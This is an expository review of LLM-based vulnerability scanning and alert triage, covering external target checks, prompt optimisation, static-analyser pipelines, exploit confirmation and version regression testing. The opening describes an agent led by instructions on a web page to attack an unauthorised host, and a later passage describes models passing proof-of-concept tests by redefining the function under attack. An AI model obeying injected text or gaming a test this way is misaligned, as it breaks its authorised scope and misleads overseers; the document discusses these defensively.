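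Some rules are too important to enforce only through a prompt. An agent told to attack only the authorised host may still attack another one by chance, because the instruction has dropped out of its context, or because a web page it reads contains an instruction to do so. On the platform, the agent therefore only proposes commands. A separate program runs each command only if its target is on the authorised list. Rewording the prompt or manipulating the model cannot change that list.

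The same program stops tools that run too long. One scan that normally took less than an hour ran for six because a tool had no time limit. If very long runs become rarer according to a power law with exponent α, the best limit is

β = αv / c

where v is the value of a completed run and c is the cost per minute. With v/c at 60 minutes and α at 0.5, the limit is 30 minutes. A limit can itself make results vary, since a slow server may push a test past it on one day and not on another. The design therefore marks any type of vulnerability that ran out of time as incompletely tested.

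The incidents in the paper are observations from a working system, but Noumi and colleagues say that all their quantitative claims are analytic. They did not compare repeated scans with and without these measures, so nobody knows how much more repeatable the findings became. The argument for the target check needs less evidence because it holds for any model, as long as every command passes through the check and the check identifies the target correctly. The argument that findings become more repeatable is weaker, because a few remaining decisions, such as which page to test first, could still cause most of the variation. The researchers also accept some variation on purpose, leaving the temperature for each agent unfixed because they want the agents to explore.

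### Searching for a better prompt

A team can also use a program to search for a prompt that works well. In GEPA, a widely used method, a model reads examples of its own mistakes, rewrites the prompt and tests the new version, and the program keeps the best versions. *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) adapted this method to alert triage and tested it on four types of alert from a large company's security operations centre.

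For each type, the program developed instructions on 100 alerts and applied them to 150 later ones. The company's analysts' decisions served as the correct answers. *REFINE* accepts only instructions that caught every threat among the first 100 alerts, whereas GEPA and another method, ACE, mainly maximise accuracy. All of them used the model DeepSeek-V3.2. The counts below combine the later alerts of all four types and are calculated from the published averages over three runs.

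| Instructions | Threats missed (of 150) | Harmless alerts closed (of 450) |
|---|---|---|
| Not optimised | 18 | 265 |
| GEPA | 51 | 398 |
| ACE | 37 | 379 |
| *REFINE* | 12 | 301 |

GEPA closed 133 more harmless alerts than the agent without optimised instructions but missed 51 threats instead of 18, so the search mostly made the agent more likely to close alerts rather than better at telling threats from harmless alerts. *REFINE* modestly improved both numbers. All 12 threats it missed were suspicious processes on a computer, and it missed about one in five threats of that type. On alerts about stolen password hashes, its accuracy was 91% on the alerts used for the search and 54% on later alerts. It caught every threat of this type but closed slightly fewer harmless alerts than the agent without optimised instructions.

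The search took 1,000 trial judgments for each type of alert. The finished instructions add about 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to every request, compared with 18,000 to 58,000 for ACE. Chen and colleagues also repeat the search on recent alerts whenever accuracy falls or spot checks reveal a missed threat.

A prompt found this way may not be robust. The search selects wording that works with one model, and the researchers did not test whether the results held when the finished instructions were reworded. They also ran the search again when they switched to another model, Kimi-K2.6, so their results do not show whether instructions optimised for one model work with another. *SecureForge* (2026) uses GEPA to find system prompts that make models write code with fewer flaws. It scores each prompt by how often a static analyser flags the code.

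### Combining a model with static analysis

In the most common combination, a static analyser searches the code and a model reviews the alerts. *ZeroFalse* (2025), for example, gives the model different guidance for each type of weakness, because an SQL injection requires different checks from other flaws. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), industrial systems of this kind have removed most false alarms while keeping recall high. The paper also cites evidence that coding agents used as filters can dismiss real vulnerabilities.

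Such a system should be more repeatable than a model searching alone, because the analyser produces the same list every time and only the decision to keep or dismiss each alert can change. A team can measure that variation by running the review twice on the same list. But *Trusting the Tool* notes that earlier evaluations measured only the final output of such systems and did not separate how the model treats correct evidence from how it treats incorrect evidence. A model that accepts the analyser's alerts too readily would give stable answers but keep the false alarms.

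The analyser also limits what the system can find. If it detects 60 of 100 flaws and the model keeps 95% of them, the team sees 57. Snyk's benchmark suggested that models and analysers miss different problems, so a separate scan by the model could find some of the other 40. However, its findings would bring back the variation that the fixed list avoided. Review costs grow with the number of alerts, which can be large for a noisy analyser.

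In IRIS, another system that *Trusting the Tool* describes, the model runs first. It works out how untrusted data can move through the program, and the analyser uses the result to search the whole repository. Judging from this design, if a team saved the model's output and reused it, later scans of unchanged code should give the same findings, but they would also repeat any mistake the model made the first time.

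### Confirming a finding by running it

Executing a test can expose errors that a model makes in every run. For example, all 25 of Snyk's scans of one project reported the same false SQL injection, and an attempt to exploit it would have failed.

*SmartPoC* (2025) applies this idea to smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. A model turns a bug report into an executable test and inserts checks, and the system uses the results of the run to decide whether the bug is confirmed. Experts agreed with 98.32% of the confirmations on one dataset and 98.65% on another. These figures measure precision, so they don't account for real bugs that the system failed to confirm, which may happen when the model writes a bad test.

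A test can also succeed for the wrong reason, for instance because the model redefined the function it was supposed to attack. *SmartPoC* uses rules to filter out such tests but may miss subtle cases. *PoC-Gym* (2026) normally requires the program to finish without an error, print an agreed marker, and reach the suspicious line of code. The last requirement makes cheating harder, but *PoC-Gym* drops it when the prompt omits the analyser's path through the code.

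Confirmation still depends partly on chance, because the model gets a limited number of attempts. If each attempt has a 30% chance of producing a working test, five attempts will confirm the flaw 83% of the time, and two scans will disagree about it 28% of the time. But a team can save a working test and run it again without the model. This would show whether a developer had repaired the flaw or the scanner had missed it. Semgrep described confusion between these two cases in vulnerability-tracking software. The main drawbacks of confirmation are that it requires extra attempts and a safe environment for running the software, which is easier to provide for a small contract than for a company's whole network.

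### Testing a change before accepting it

Every remedy described so far changes the tool, and providers may change it too. A regression test runs a fixed set of cases before and after a change to show what got worse. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes running one whenever the model, the prompt or the reference documents change, but does not report a trial. The test would compare whether the answers break specific rules, because their wording can't be expected to stay identical.

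Trials outside vulnerability detection show that a fixed test set can catch real deterioration. *ReCatcher* (2025) compared models that write Python code and found, for example, that GPT-4o handled missing imports worse than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. In *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026), researchers deliberately damaged a system that processes support tickets. When they removed its main safety rules, the share of answers that followed policy fell by more than 90 percentage points on both sets of 60 tickets, and the test blocked the change. It also blocked a milder change that lowered this share by only 2 points, or about one ticket, on one set. A threshold this strict would probably block some harmless changes too.

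Small, selected test sets can also mislead. *Does ISO-Grounded NFR Specification Improve LLM Code Generation?* (2026) reran the same snapshot of GPT-5.4 on programming tasks some months after the first test. On 30 tasks, selected partly by whether the model had passed them the first time, the pass rate differed by 14 percentage points between the two runs. On the full set of 164 tasks, it differed by about one point, and 97.6% of the individual results were the same.

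This result supports pinning, which means requesting a dated snapshot instead of a name that the provider can point to a newer model. Noumi and colleagues recommend it, along with a short test before each series of scans. However, *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) warns that a provider may still alter the weights behind a pinned snapshot.

The same study repeated its requests to each version to separate the effect of a version change from ordinary sampling variation, and concluded that a single request is too noisy. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) compared single runs from two consecutive days. A database function that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote on the first day passed every test, but the one it wrote the next day failed a security test. The paper suggests that the provider had silently changed its infrastructure, but sampling could equally explain the difference.

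The case for testing several prompts is inferred from the earlier experiments. In Litvak's study, for example, a prompt that suited one email agent made another block most legitimate mail. A team that compared a new model with an old one using only one prompt could mistake a poor match between the prompt and the new model for a general weakness of that model.

There is also little direct evidence on where to set the threshold for accepting a change. *CASPER* (2026) discusses an argument for judging groups of similar cases, because a single changed answer may be chance and an overall average can hide a serious loss in one area. For a code scanner, the groups could be types of vulnerability, with patched functions grouped separately to reveal a rise in false alarms.

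Suppose a new version misses 12 of 200 known vulnerabilities that the old version found, and finds 4 that the old one missed. Recall has fallen by 4 percentage points, but the 95% interval for the true loss runs from about 0 to 8. A team that tolerates a loss of up to 10 points could accept the new version, while a team with a limit of 5 would need more cases to decide. Testing each version on 200 vulnerable and 200 patched functions, with three prompts and five runs per prompt, takes 6,000 requests. Nobody has to review the findings by hand, because the correct answers are already known.

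The team should not use the same cases to improve its prompts. *REFINE*'s drop from 91% to 54% on one type of alert shows that a score on familiar cases can be a poor predictor of performance on new ones.
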